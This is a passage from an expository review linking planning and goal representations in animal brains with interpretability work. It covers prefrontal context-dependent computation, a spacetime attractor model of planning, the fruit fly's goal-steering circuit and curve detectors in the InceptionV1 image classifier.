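If single neurons are hard to label, researchers can instead study how the activity of a whole population changes over time. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They showed monkeys a cloud of moving dots that drifted mostly left or right and were mostly red or green. On each trial, a cue indicated whether the monkey should report the direction or the colour and ignore the other. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers, depending on the cue.

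In recordings from about 1,400 single neurons and small clusters of neurons, signals about both motion and colour reached the prefrontal cortex in both contexts, at roughly similar strength, but only the relevant one affected the choice. This suggests that the brain does not block the irrelevant information before it reaches the area.

To find out how this could work, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network of 100 units on a simplified version of the task. Units in a recurrent network feed back into one another, so the network's activity at one moment depends on its activity just before. The trained network's activity resembled the neural activity in the monkeys, and the researchers could inspect the network's connections.

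They found that in each context the network had a line of nearly stable states. Activity that started on the line stayed there, and activity pushed off it soon returned. A position on the line represented the evidence so far, with one choice at each end. A burst of motion or colour pushed the activity off the line. In the motion context, activity pushed by motion returned to a point further along the line, while activity pushed by colour returned to where it had started.

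A dot product captures this. Let the three coordinates of the activity be choice, motion and colour, so that the line runs along the first. The distance that a push $\mathbf{u}$ finally moves the activity along the line is

$$\Delta = \mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{s}$, the selection vector, depends on the connections and the context. Suppose a burst of motion gives the push (0, 1, 0) and a burst of colour gives (0, 0, 1). If $\mathbf{s}$ = (1, 1, 0) in the motion context, motion moves the activity by 1 and colour by 0. If $\mathbf{s}$ = (1, 0, 1) in the colour context, the results are reversed. The inputs themselves never change.

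This mechanism seemed to fit the recordings, but the researchers found it in the artificial network, and other mechanisms would fit the recordings too. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly general assumptions a network can solve such a task in three ways, or with any mixture of them. The table shows how each would treat a burst of colour.

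| What changes with context | Colour context | Motion context |
|---|---|---|
| The selection vector | (1, 0, 1) · (0, 0, 1) = 1 | (1, 1, 0) · (0, 0, 1) = 0 |
| The input's push off the line | (1, 1, 1) · (0, 0, 1) = 1 | (1, 1, 1) · (0, 0, 0) = 0 |
| The input's push along the line | (1, 1, 1) · (1, 0, 0) = 1 | (1, 1, 1) · (0, 0, 0) = 0 |

The last two rows can be consistent with recordings in which the irrelevant signal arrives at almost full strength, because a small change in the push can determine whether the signal affects the decision. Suppose $\mathbf{s}$ is (1, 0, 0) in both contexts, and colour gives the push (0.1, 0, 1) when it is relevant and (0, 0, 1) when it isn't. The two pushes differ in length by about half a percent, but only the first moves the decision a little with every burst.

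In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) found this ambiguity in prefrontal recordings from monkeys. They fitted two kinds of model, one in which the recurrent connections behaved differently in each context and one in which the context subtly changed the inputs. Both described the recordings equally well. Mante co-wrote both papers, so this finding didn't come from a rival laboratory defending its own theory.

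Pagan and colleagues asked whether individual animals might differ. They trained many rats to listen to a train of high and low clicks from the left and right, and to report either which side had more clicks or which pitch was more common. All the rats did the task well, but recordings suggested that they used different mixtures of the three solutions. These solutions should also produce different behaviour. If context changes the push along the line, a click affects the decision at once. With the other two solutions, the activity first has to settle, so clicks just before the decision have less time to affect it. The rats' choices showed the expected relation to their neural activity.

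So the prefrontal cortex may not select information in a single way, even within one species and one task. That possibility makes it hard to infer a mechanism from good performance, in brains or in trained networks. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) showed in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* that networks with the simplest kind of structured connectivity can only change their inputs, and that changing the selection vector requires a richer pattern of connections. Measuring connections might therefore distinguish between explanations that measuring activity alone cannot.

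### Holding several future steps at once

The decisions in these experiments involve one choice each, but a plan has several steps. A brain could represent those steps one after another in the same neurons, like someone silently rehearsing directions, or all at once in different neurons.

Recordings from the prefrontal cortex favour the list, at least in some tasks. Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, showed monkeys three targets in turn from a hexagon of six. After a delay, the monkeys had to look at the three targets in the same order. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) describes the main finding, which is that activity during the delay separated into three nearly independent sets of directions, called subspaces, one for each place in the sequence. A readout of the second subspace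 gives the second target, almost regardless of the first and third. Many of the neurons took part in only one subspace.

In *A Cellular Basis for Mapping Behavioural Structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2023) report a related finding in mice that repeatedly visited four rewarded places in a fixed order on a grid of nine platforms. Each new task moved the rewards but kept the loop of four. Many neurons in the medial frontal cortex tracked progress towards the next goal, firing, for example, halfway there whether the route was long or short. Others fired at a fixed point in the loop after the mouse had been at a particular place, such as two rewards later. Because the loop repeats, these neurons together carry information about the steps still to come, and their activity shifts forward as the mouse moves. The correlations between these neurons persisted while the mice rested.

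In both studies the animals already knew the sequence, so the recordings show how the cortex stores a series of steps but not how it works one out. An older experiment by Mushiake and colleagues (2006) comes closer to planning. Monkeys used a joystick to steer a cursor through a small maze to a goal that changed from trial to trial. Before the first movement, some prefrontal neurons fired for a particular cursor movement at a particular step, such as a move to the left at the third step. Neurons in the primary motor cortex mostly tracked arm movements instead. The plan was evidently present before the monkey acted, so the result passes the decoding test. But the recordings don't show how the activity for the separate steps was coordinated to form a path that reaches the goal.

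### From a sense of direction to a plan

To answer that question, Jensen and colleagues propose a theory that builds on attractor networks, which are recurrent networks whose connections pull their activity towards certain stable patterns. Mante and colleagues' network, with its line of stable states, is one example. A simpler one is the ring attractor, which fruit flies use to keep track of their heading.

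In a simple model of heading, eight neurons form a circle, each preferring a heading 45 degrees from the next. Neurons with similar preferences excite each other, and neurons with very different preferences inhibit each other. If the neurons for north and north-east start to fire, they excite each other and suppress the ones for south and west, and the activity settles into a single bump on the circle. Two bumps on opposite sides can't last because each inhibits the other, which suits heading, since an animal can't face both north and south. The connections limit the network to one heading at a time, and input from the senses determines which one. If the view vaguely suggests north and the sense of movement suggests north-east, the bump settles between the two.

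The spacetime attractor, a circuit proposed by Jensen and colleagues, applies the same idea to paths. Each neuron has a preferred place and a preferred delay, measured in actions. A neuron with a delay of 0 fires if the animal is at the neuron's preferred place now, and one with a delay of 3 fires if the animal expects to be at that neuron's preferred place after three actions. The circuit represents a whole path as one pattern of activity, with one active place at each delay.

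The connections copy the map of the environment. A neuron for a place at delay 2 excites the neurons for neighbouring places at delays 1 and 3, because a path through that place could include them. Neurons for different places at the same delay inhibit each other. The neurons for delay 0 receive the present location as input. The neurons for later delays receive input indicating how much reward each place will offer at that time. If someone has a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket for two hours after that, the neuron for the restaurant at delay 2 receives a reward signal, and so does the neuron for the cinema at delay 4.

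When the network has settled, the activity of the neuron for place $i$ at delay $\delta$ satisfies roughly

$$r_{\delta}(i) \;\propto\; e^{\beta R_{\delta}(i)} \times \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, r_{\delta-1}(j) \times \sum_{k} A_{ki}\, r_{\delta+1}(k).$$

Here $R_\delta(i)$ is the reward at that place and time, $\beta$ sets how strongly reward counts, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a single action leads from $j$ to $i$ and 0 otherwise. Inhibition keeps the total activity at each delay equal to 1. A place gets more activity if it is rewarding, if the animal could reach it from a likely previous place, and if the animal could go on to a likely next place. Because these three factors multiply, a place gets no activity if any of them is zero.

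For example, suppose a mouse is at a junction with a left arm that leads to the goal and a right arm that is a dead end. The mouse will take two steps and can't stand still, so it will end up either at the goal, by way of the left arm, or back at the start, by way of either arm. Suppose also that the reward gives the goal a factor of 10 and everything else a factor of 1. At first the neurons for "left next" and "right next" each have ½ of the activity. At delay 2, the goal gets 10 × ½ = 5 and the start gets 1 × (½ + ½) = 1, which inhibition scales to 5/6 and 1/6. Back at delay 1, "left" leads to both places and gets 5/6 + 1/6 = 1, while "right" leads only to the start and gets 1/6. Scaling gives "left" 86% of the activity. After a few more rounds it settles at 91%, and the mouse goes left. Weighting the three possible paths exactly (10 for the one that reaches the goal and 1 for each of the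 other two) would give 11/12, or 92%, so the network approximates the exact calculation well here.

All the paths, down the left arm and the right, competed at once through connections between neighbouring steps. By the definition used here this is planning, and arguably also search, although the network doesn't simulate one path after another. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an earlier model that does plan by sampling imagined sequences of actions. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the attractor for familiar places and slower sequential search for new ones.

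### Tests on four tasks and in trained networks

Jensen and colleagues tested the circuit in simulated mazes of 16 places with four tasks of increasing difficulty. The goal never moved in the first task and changed between trials in the second. In the third, it moved during each trial, so the agent had to intercept it. In the fourth, every place had a random reward between −1 and 1 at every moment. The agent had to collect as much reward as it could in six actions, and taking the best reward now could mean missing a better one later.

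Jensen and colleagues compared the spacetime attractor with two standard models. Temporal-difference learning gradually learns from experience how good each place is, so it handled only the first task well. The successor representation stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place from any other and combines this with the current rewards. It handled a new goal on each trial but not a moving one, because it doesn't track when the agent will be in each place. The spacetime attractor did well on all four tasks. The comparison is a little unfair to the older models, since they had no representation of time. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that adding one would help, so the attractor's advantage comes partly from how it represents the problem.

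The more interesting result concerns networks that nobody designed to work this way. Jensen and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 800 units to produce the best next action in the fourth task, with a penalty on strong activity and large weights. The training rewarded only the next action and didn't ask for a representation of later ones. The networks developed one anyway:

- Linear probes could read the places the agent would visit at each later step, even when the agent's current place was one that the probes had never seen in training.
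- The connections between the directions for successive steps matched the map of the maze, with a correlation of 0.91, against 0.72 for the maps of other mazes. The second figure is high probably because all mazes on the same small grid have a lot in common.
- In a maze with a good path and a slightly worse one, weak stimulation of a place on the worse path did little. Strong stimulation switched the whole representation to that path, including steps that the researchers had not stimulated.

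Other networks learned to plan in mazes whose walls changed on every trial. They represented moves instead of places, such as "in two actions, go from here to there", and a wall inhibited the moves that would pass through it. A network planning a drive could similarly rule out every route through a street closed by roadworks without changing its connections.

Researchers have evidence on decoding, intervention and mechanism together for these artificial networks, but not for planning in the prefrontal cortex. A network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban stores its plans in a similar form. However, the fourth task, which has a separate reward for every place and moment, nearly requires a code of this kind. Networks trained on the easier tasks did not reliably develop it, and they needed less activity and smaller weights. Jensen and colleagues infer that animals may also solve easy tasks by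 simpler means, using other parts of the brain. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who fails to find the code in an animal can always say the task was too easy.

### What the reviewers doubted

The journal eLife published the first version of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* in March 2026, together with two public reviews, and a revised version in October. The editors judged the evidence solid for most of the claims but thought it unclear whether the network was really an attractor.

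An attractor in the usual sense holds its pattern through its own connections. For instance, a ring attractor can keep a bump of activity in the dark. One reviewer noted that the trained networks ran for very few time steps, and the other asked whether a path would persist once the inputs stopped. In the revised version, Jensen and colleagues switched off the hand-built circuit's reward input after the network had settled, and the path dissolved into diffuse activity around the starting point. They now state that the stable patterns depend on continuing input. After strong stimulation had switched the trained networks to the worse path, they returned to the better one as soon as the stimulation stopped, whereas the hand-built circuit could stay on the worse path. "Attractor" is still a fair word for a network that settles, but the theory needs another mechanism to maintain the goal.

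The reviewers also asked where the reward inputs come from, and one suspected that these inputs already contain most of the plan. That seems too strong, because in the junction example the input favours the goal but contains no information about the left arm, which the network has to infer from the map. Some other part of the brain must still determine what each place will be worth at each future moment and send that signal to the neurons with the right delay. Jensen and colleagues discuss possible sources of the signal but otherwise assume that the rewards are known. Their model therefore explains how a goal could become a path, but not how the brain chooses a goal.

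A third doubt was whether the circuit could plan far ahead. Most of the simulations cover only six actions, and each further action needs another full set of neurons. In longer tests added to the revised version, the circuit reliably planned 15 actions and sometimes 30 in a noiseless maze of 100 places, provided that it received information about how far away the goal was. When it failed, it typically produced a path that jumped straight from the start to the goal, because the reward signal had overwhelmed the map. Jensen and colleagues reply that people rarely plan more than six or seven steps at one level of detail. They also built a two-level version, in which one network plans a route between regions and another fills in the steps within each region. This version could plan a route of 40 actions, but the researchers had divided the maze into regions themselves, and it is not yet known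 how a brain would learn such divisions.

One reviewer asked whether any network trained on a task with future steps would develop something similar. The best reply is that the network's connections match the map of the maze, which we would not expect if the network merely tracked the passage of time. In a further test added to the revised version, Jensen and colleagues imposed the code for future places and used an optimiser to find the best connections, which were again close to the map.

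None of this shows that the prefrontal cortex works this way. Donnarumma and colleagues have a different model that reproduces the main findings of the maze and target experiments. In it, groups of neurons for each step exchange probabilities about places and actions. Jensen and colleagues write that existing data can't test their theory directly, and the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025), an announcement from the institute where Jensen works, names experiments in a real brain as the next step. The most direct experiment would be to stimulate the neurons that stand for a certain place three actions from now. If the theory is right, the animal should become more likely to be there after three actions, but not after one or two.

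## The fruit fly's steering circuit, a goal signal traced cell by cell

Researchers have already successfully stimulated the neurons that represent a goal in the fruit fly *Drosophila* and watched where the animal goes, though the goal is much simpler than a place in a maze. A walking fly can keep to a chosen compass direction for hundreds of body lengths, correcting its heading whenever something knocks it off course. Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, traced how the fly's brain does this. The circuit they traced is probably the clearest counterexample to the idea that goals are hard to explain.

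The circuit lies in the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain, and has three main types of neuron:

- EPG cells represent the fly's heading. They form the ring attractor described above.
- FC2 cells represent the goal, the direction in which the fly is trying to walk.
- PFL3 cells receive both signals and make the fly turn left or right.

### Separating the goal from the heading

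Mussells Pires and colleagues tethered each fly on a ball floating on air so the fly could walk in place. A bright bar on the surrounding screen moved as the fly turned, much as the sun would. Hungry, warm flies often walked for a long time with the bar at one angle, but the angle differed from fly to fly, so the picture on the screen didn't determine the goal.

Under a microscope, the active EPG cells formed a single bump whose position represented an angle, and so did the active FC2 cells. While a fly walks straight towards its goal, its heading and its goal are the same angle, so either bump could represent either one. To tell them apart, the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds. To the fly, this looks as if something has spun it round, so its heading has changed. Its goal presumably hasn't, especially if the fly then turns back to its old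 direction.

In trials where the flies did turn back, the EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump, on average, stayed where it was. The main analysis used only 7% of trials, because the researchers wanted to be sure that the goal had not changed and that the signal was clear. When they loosened the inclusion criteria to cover 59% of trials, the result was much the same.

They then tested whether the FC2 bump affects behaviour. In flies whose FC2 cells carried a light-sensitive channel, they aimed a laser at one of two spots about half the width of the FC2 array apart. If position represents direction, the two spots should represent nearly opposite goals. The flies' walking direction depended on which spot the laser hit, and the two directions differed by 166 degrees on average. Flies without the channel did not change direction with the laser's position.

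This is close to changing the walker's destination from the station to the harbour. A fly turned left or right depending on which way it was already facing, so the laser wasn't forcing a particular movement. The fly also walked faster once it faced the new goal.

### How the circuit turns two directions into a turn

The heading $H$ and the goal $G$ are angles, in degrees clockwise from some landmark. The circuit must turn the fly right if the goal is clockwise of the heading and left if it is anticlockwise. It does this with 24 PFL3 cells, 12 of which send their output to the right side of the brain and 12 to the left.

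The cells form 12 pairs, one for each of 12 evenly spaced directions $\theta_j$. Both cells in a pair receive the same goal signal, which is strongest when $G = \theta_j$. They also receive heading signals, but the wiring shifts these by an angle $\varphi$ in opposite directions. If each cell adds its two inputs and squares the result, the responses are

$$R_j = \big[\cos(H - \theta_j + \varphi) + \cos(G - \theta_j)\big]^2, \qquad L_j = \big[\cos(H - \theta_j - \varphi) + \cos(G - \theta_j)\big]^2.$$

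Expanding each bracket gives two squared cosines and a product. Over 12 evenly spaced directions, each squared cosine averages ½, so together they contribute 12 to each side. The product can be rewritten using $2\cos a\cos b = \cos(a-b) + \cos(a+b)$. The second part cancels over the 12 directions, and the first no longer depends on $\theta_j$. The totals are therefore

$$R = 12\,[1 + \cos(G - H - \varphi)], \qquad L = 12\,[1 + \cos(G - H + \varphi)],$$

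and the difference between them is

$$R - L = 24 \sin\varphi\, \sin(G - H).$$

The wiring suggests a shift of about 67.5 degrees. For a fly heading towards 0 degrees with a goal at 60 degrees, $R$ is 23.9 and $L$ is 4.7, and this difference of 19.2 turns the fly right, towards its goal. With the goal at 180 degrees, $R$ and $L$ are both 7.4, so the fly gets no signal to turn even though it is facing directly away from its goal.

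The squaring is essential in this derivation. If the cells only added their inputs, the cosines would cancel on both sides, and $R - L$ would be zero for every goal. Some other nonlinearity would also do, and real neurons don't square their inputs, since a square would make a strongly inhibited cell fire hard. Mussells Pires and colleagues fitted their recordings with a smoother function:

$$r = a \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,b(x + c)}\big), \qquad x = \cos(H - H_{\text{pref}}) + 0.63\cos(G - G_{\text{pref}}).$$

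$H_{\text{pref}}$ and $G_{\text{pref}}$ are the cell's preferred heading and goal, $a$ is 29.23 spikes per second, $b$ is 2.17 and $c$ is −0.7. The function stays near zero for low inputs, then bends upwards into a nearly straight line. Because of the factor of 0.63, the goal influences a cell less than the heading does.

The fit explained 95% of the variance in the cells' average responses, but only about 30% of the variance in their firing from one fiftieth of a second to the next. The low figure is probably mostly due to random spiking, which a measure of explainable variance would have excluded. More interestingly, the fitted angle between a cell's preferred heading and preferred goal was 48 degrees, not the 67.5 expected from the wiring. Errors in estimating the preferred headings could account for some of the gap. The researchers used the wiring's angles in their model of the whole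 population, and the simulated fly settles almost exactly on its goal.

### Testing the steering cells

The formula implies that the right-hand cells should be most active when the fly faces about 67.5 degrees to the left of its goal, and the left-hand cells when it faces equally far to the right. When Mussells Pires and colleagues imaged the ends of the PFL3 cells, they found that activity peaked about 70 degrees to either side. Activity rose on one side about a tenth of a second before the fly turned to that side.

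Stimulating the PFL3 cells on one side also made the flies turn that way. Strong stimulation of PFL1 cells, which look similar but have different connections, did not. On 8% of trials the PFL3 cells responded to the laser but the fly failed to turn, so something further along the circuit can apparently override them. One candidate is a neuron called DNa02, which carries steering commands out of the brain. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) found that DNa02 combines the goal-directed signal from PFL3 cells with steering signals driven by smell and temperature.

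The hardest test was to predict what would happen if some of the PFL3 cells stopped working. A fly with half of these cells can still hold some directions, so the researchers had to make each fly aim for several. They blew air from one of six directions, which made the fly walk upwind, then turned off the air and checked whether it kept to the remembered direction. Flies with roughly 10 of their 24 PFL3 cells genetically silenced held about 0.5 to 1.3 fewer directions than control flies, which agreed with simulations in which 7 to 17 cells were missing. Few accounts of a goal in any brain predict the size of a deficit. The effect was small, however, and a second method of silencing produced a weaker trend that wasn't statistically significant.

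### When the fly faces directly away from its goal

Because the formula uses a sine, the turning signal is zero both at the target and in the opposite direction. Engineers know this problem from devices that keep an antenna or a gun pointed at a target, which can get stuck pointing directly away from it. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, looked for this fault in flies and didn't find it. Flies facing away from their goal turned fast, and they turned no more slowly after a jump of 180 degrees than after a jump of 90.

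Westeinde and colleagues traced the difference to another cell type, PFL2, which receives almost the same inputs as PFL3 but with the heading shifted by 180 degrees. Putting that shift into the simplified formula gives a total of

$$P = 12\,[1 - \cos(G - H)],$$

which is 0 when the fly faces its goal and 24 when it faces directly away. Each PFL2 cell sends its output to both sides of the brain, so it can't tell the fly which way to turn, but it can make an existing turn stronger. Suppose a later cell on each side adds the PFL2 signal to its PFL3 signal and squares the sum. The difference between the sides is then

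$$(R + P)^2 - (L + P)^2 = (R - L)(R + L + 2P).$$

$R - L$ is about 3.9 whether a fly is 10 or 170 degrees off course. At 10 degrees, $P$ is 0.2 and strengthens the turn by about 1%. At 170 degrees, $P$ is 23.8 and makes the turn about four times as strong. At exactly 180 degrees the difference is still zero, but with $P$ included, the slightest wobble turns the fly around. Westeinde and colleagues used a different nonlinearity and took connection strengths from the wiring map, but their model works on the same principle. It also suggests that the fly doesn't turn hard all the time because strong corrections near the goal would make it overshoot and swing back and forth.

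The experiments support this account. PFL2 activity was lowest when flies faced their goal and highest when they faced away. When Westeinde and colleagues activated the cells artificially, the flies turned in unpredictable directions and stopped walking forward or stepped backward.

That last result shows the limits of inferring what cells do from a wiring map. Before any of these recordings, *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) had proposed, from anatomy, that PFL3 cells steer the fly towards a goal and that PFL2 cells direct forward walking. It was right about PFL3 cells but largely wrong about PFL2 cells, since activating them reduced forward speed.

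### How the fly sets and stores its goal

Mussells Pires and colleagues wrote that FC2 cells communicate the goal but don't necessarily store it. The bump of FC2 activity sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term direction seemed unchanged, so the memory of the goal may be stored in the strengths of connections or in molecules inside the cells.

Later work makes storage outside the bump more plausible. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, kept flies walking in virtual reality for a week or more. Many flies held a preferred direction for days, though with long detours, and one ended up 264 metres from its starting point. After 12 hours of darkness without the bar, when they could only walk in circles, flies went back to the same direction. It would be surprising if a bump of activity lasted through the darkness,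 but nobody has yet found what stores the direction.

In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) studied a goal that flies learn and revise within minutes. Their flies followed the edge of a virtual trail of cider vinegar by repeatedly walking out of the smell and coming back. When the trail vanished while a fly was outside it, the fly kept walking in the direction that had led back to it, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres. The behaviour fits a model in which the fly stores a direction and, each time it enters the smell, updates that direction by mixing in its current heading.

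In six flies, the researchers imaged the FC2 and EPG cells together. When a fly was outside the trail, its FC2 bump began to point towards the trail's edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing FC2 cells impaired the flies' returns to the trail. This is stronger evidence for a goal signal than the jumping bar experiment alone, because the goal direction changed before the heading did, without the experimenter rotating the fly. Siliciano and colleagues hypothesize that the stored direction is a pattern of connection strengths onto cells in the same structure as FC2.

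It is less clear whether the circuit ever chooses between goals. Stimulating some FC2 cells suppresses the others, and Mussells Pires and colleagues suggested that this keeps the fly to a single goal. *How the fly holds a single goal* (Nanni and Lee, 2026) concludes from the wiring that most of this suppression comes from four cells that inhibit all FC2 cells about equally. FC2 also lacks the local excitation that lets a ring attractor pick one bump of activity over another. On this account, FC2 refines a goal that other cells have already chosen, probably in a network that feeds into it. The evidence is one fly's wiring and simulations, and the four cells have only tentatively been identified as inhibitory. Nanni and Lee propose testing the account by silencing these cells while imaging FC2.

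### What made this possible, and what the fly doesn't do

The wiring map gave researchers a short list of cells that receive both heading and goal signals, along with the angles for the model. Genetic tools then let them record, stimulate or silence nearly the same cells in one fly after another. Wiring maps and genetic tools are far more limited for a monkey's prefrontal cortex, where an electrode records whichever neurons happen to be nearby.

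The goal itself also helped, because it is a single angle. Researchers can estimate it from the direction in which a fly walks, and the brain lays it out in order across a strip of tissue, in the same format as the heading. (How much of the success is due to this simplicity is a question for the comparison of cases below.)

The FC2 signal counts as a goal representation because moving it changes where the fly goes. The circuit steers much as a thermostat works, by comparing a current value with a set value and acting on the difference. But the fly also sets its own value, remembers it overnight and changes it with experience.

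This circuit doesn't explain planning, because nothing in it represents a second step. If a wall stood in the way, the steering cells would keep turning the fly towards it. The known parts also don't compare two possible directions and pick the better one, as a mouse at a junction must. And a compass direction is a very concrete goal. A goal such as winning a game has no position on a ring of angles, and an experimenter couldn't read it from the direction the player is facing.

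## Curve detectors in an image classifier

Researchers who traced the fly's steering circuit needed a wiring map and genetic tools for switching cells on and off. An artificial network's wiring map is already available because every connection is stored as a number in a file. Researchers can also record all its neurons while showing it as many images as they like. Chris Olah listed these kinds of advantages in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) and urged researchers to exploit them ruthlessly. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had already spent several years using them to study one image classifier, and the current use of the terms "features" and "circuits" comes largely from their work.

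The classifier, InceptionV1, dates from 2014 and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. A neuron for vertical edges produces a map of where the vertical edges are. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and turns a negative total into zero, as in the model of a simple cell.

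*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the "Circuits" series in the online journal Distill. It made three claims, which the team called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, the weights between features form circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Much of the method came from visual neuroscience. Like Hubel and Wiesel, the team looked for images that excited a neuron, then drew artificial images and rotated them to find the angle that excited it most.

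The team chose curves as a test case because they are intermediate in complexity between edges, which researchers agree networks detect, and ears or faces, which many doubted networks detect. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons that respond to them are close enough to the input for researchers to trace their connections back to the pixels.

### Evidence that the neurons detect curves

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten neurons in the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different orientation, so one might fire for a curve that opens downward and another for one that opens upward.

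The first method used was feature visualisation, which generates an image that maximises a neuron's firing. A program starts from random noise, works out how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron, adjusts the pixels to increase its firing, and repeats this many times. The images for these ten neurons always contained curves, even when the program also rewarded variety among the images. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so this is good evidence that curves cause the firing.

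An extreme image can still be a poor guide to how a neuron responds to ordinary photographs, so the team examined one of the ten neurons more closely. It fired in 11% of cases, usually weakly. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so the team checked whether it was detecting clocks or curves. The neuron's input is a weighted sum of activity in the previous layer, so multiplying each earlier neuron's activity by its weight gives that earlier neuron's exact contribution. These contributions came from the curves in the images.

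Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. The neuron responded most strongly to images he had labelled as curves, and its weaker responses were often to flawed curves, such as flat or slightly tilted ones. Its input was most negative for curves more than 45 degrees from its preferred orientation. However, it also fired weakly for many images he had labelled as having no curve, and weak responses far outnumber strong ones.

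How much this counts against the label depends on how much weak responses matter. Suppose a neuron fires 100 times, 95 times with strength 1 and five times with strength 40. The strong responses are 5% of the total, but they supply 200 of the 295 units of activity, or 68%. When the team weighted responses by strength, curves and flawed curves accounted for 55% of the curve detector's activity.

They attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, and found that many of the supposedly unrelated images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That check is slightly circular, because it used the network's own features to decide whether an image contained a curve. The 55% figure is also modest for one of the best-studied neurons in any vision network.

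Drawings gave cleaner results because the researchers could vary one property at a time. The best drawn curves raised the neurons' responses up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. When the team rotated an image, one neuron's response faded and the neuron with the next orientation responded more strongly. Drawings of angles excited a neuron when one side lay along the neuron's preferred curve, and rounding the corner strengthened the response.

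The drawings also showed that changes in angle or curvature too small for a person to notice could shift a neuron's response by several standard deviations. So the label "curve at this orientation" predicts the neuron's average behavior much better than its response to a particular image.

### How lines become curves

The network builds its curve detectors over five layers, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*:

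1. Most neurons in the first layer are striped filters, much like simple cells, or respond to a contrast between two colours.
2. Some neurons in the second layer combine pairs of filters that are negatives of each other. They respond to an edge whichever side is darker, much like complex cells.
3. About a quarter of the neurons in the third layer detect lines. A few detect tiny curves.
4. The fourth layer has larger curve detectors, but these also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way.
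5. The ten neurons in the fifth layer respond to curves facing one way only.

A toy arch detector shows how a neuron can detect a curve by combining signals about lines at three positions. On the left, a rising line has a weight of 1 and a falling line has a weight of −1. On the right, these weights are reversed. In the centre, a flat line has a weight of 1. All other weights are zero, and the neuron subtracts 1 from the weighted sum before it fires.

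| Image | Left | Centre | Right | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arch | rising: 1 | flat: 1 | falling: 1 | 3 | 2 |
| straight flat line | flat: 0 | flat: 1 | flat: 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cup | falling: −1 | flat: 1 | rising: −1 | −1 | 0 |

The real weights follow a similar pattern. Each early curve detector connects to each later one through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. If both respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The later neuron therefore fires when early detectors detect short pieces of curve all along that path. If the two respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the path are negative, which probably explains why the weak responses to opposite curves disappear in the fifth layer.

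Symmetry makes the circuit much easier to explain. If we turn the toy detector by 180 degrees, its left and right weights change places and it detects cups instead of arches. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found the same relationship between the weights of real curve detectors. In symbols,

$$W_{a \to b} \approx W_{T(a) \to T(b)},$$

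where $W_{a \to b}$ is the set of weights from neuron $a$ to neuron $b$, and $T$ replaces each neuron with its rotated counterpart and rotates the grid of weights to match. Four early detectors and four later ones, each a quarter turn apart, have 16 sets of weights between them. But a pair can differ in only four ways: by nothing, by a quarter turn in either direction or by a half turn. A researcher who understands those four cases understands all 16. The whole curve circuit has around 50,000 weights, and symmetry reduces the amount to explain about fiftyfold.

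InceptionV1 learned neurons that are rotated versions of one another, though nobody designed it to. To test whether this symmetry suits the task, the team trained another network in which half of the neurons were built in 16 rotated copies. That network classified images badly, because the team had not tried to tune it, but it also learned curve detectors.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The most impressive evidence is the replacement circuit in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). The team wrote a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, based on their theory of the circuit instead of the trained weights. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as the originals did. The replacement was less robust to colour and texture, so the theory better explains how the network detects a curve's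 shape than how it handles the variety of real photographs.

Building a working copy from scratch almost fully meets the mechanism test, because it requires knowing how at least one version of the mechanism works.

Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe an intervention deeper in the network. Separate neurons detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and the two groups inhibit each other. Later neurons combine their outputs to detect a head facing either way. When the researchers removed a neuron labeled as detecting a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as expected if the label is correct.

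### How much of the network researchers understood

The first five layers contain 1,056 neurons, which the overview sorts into families such as lines, curves and fur. According to Olah's slides, the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage of the early layers. If that means 80% of the 1,056 neurons, they understood about 845 early neurons and about 2,155 of the remaining 8,944, or 24%. Understanding therefore fell sharply after the early layers, even though the network only classifies pictures, much as models of the visual cortex got worse between the retina and V4.

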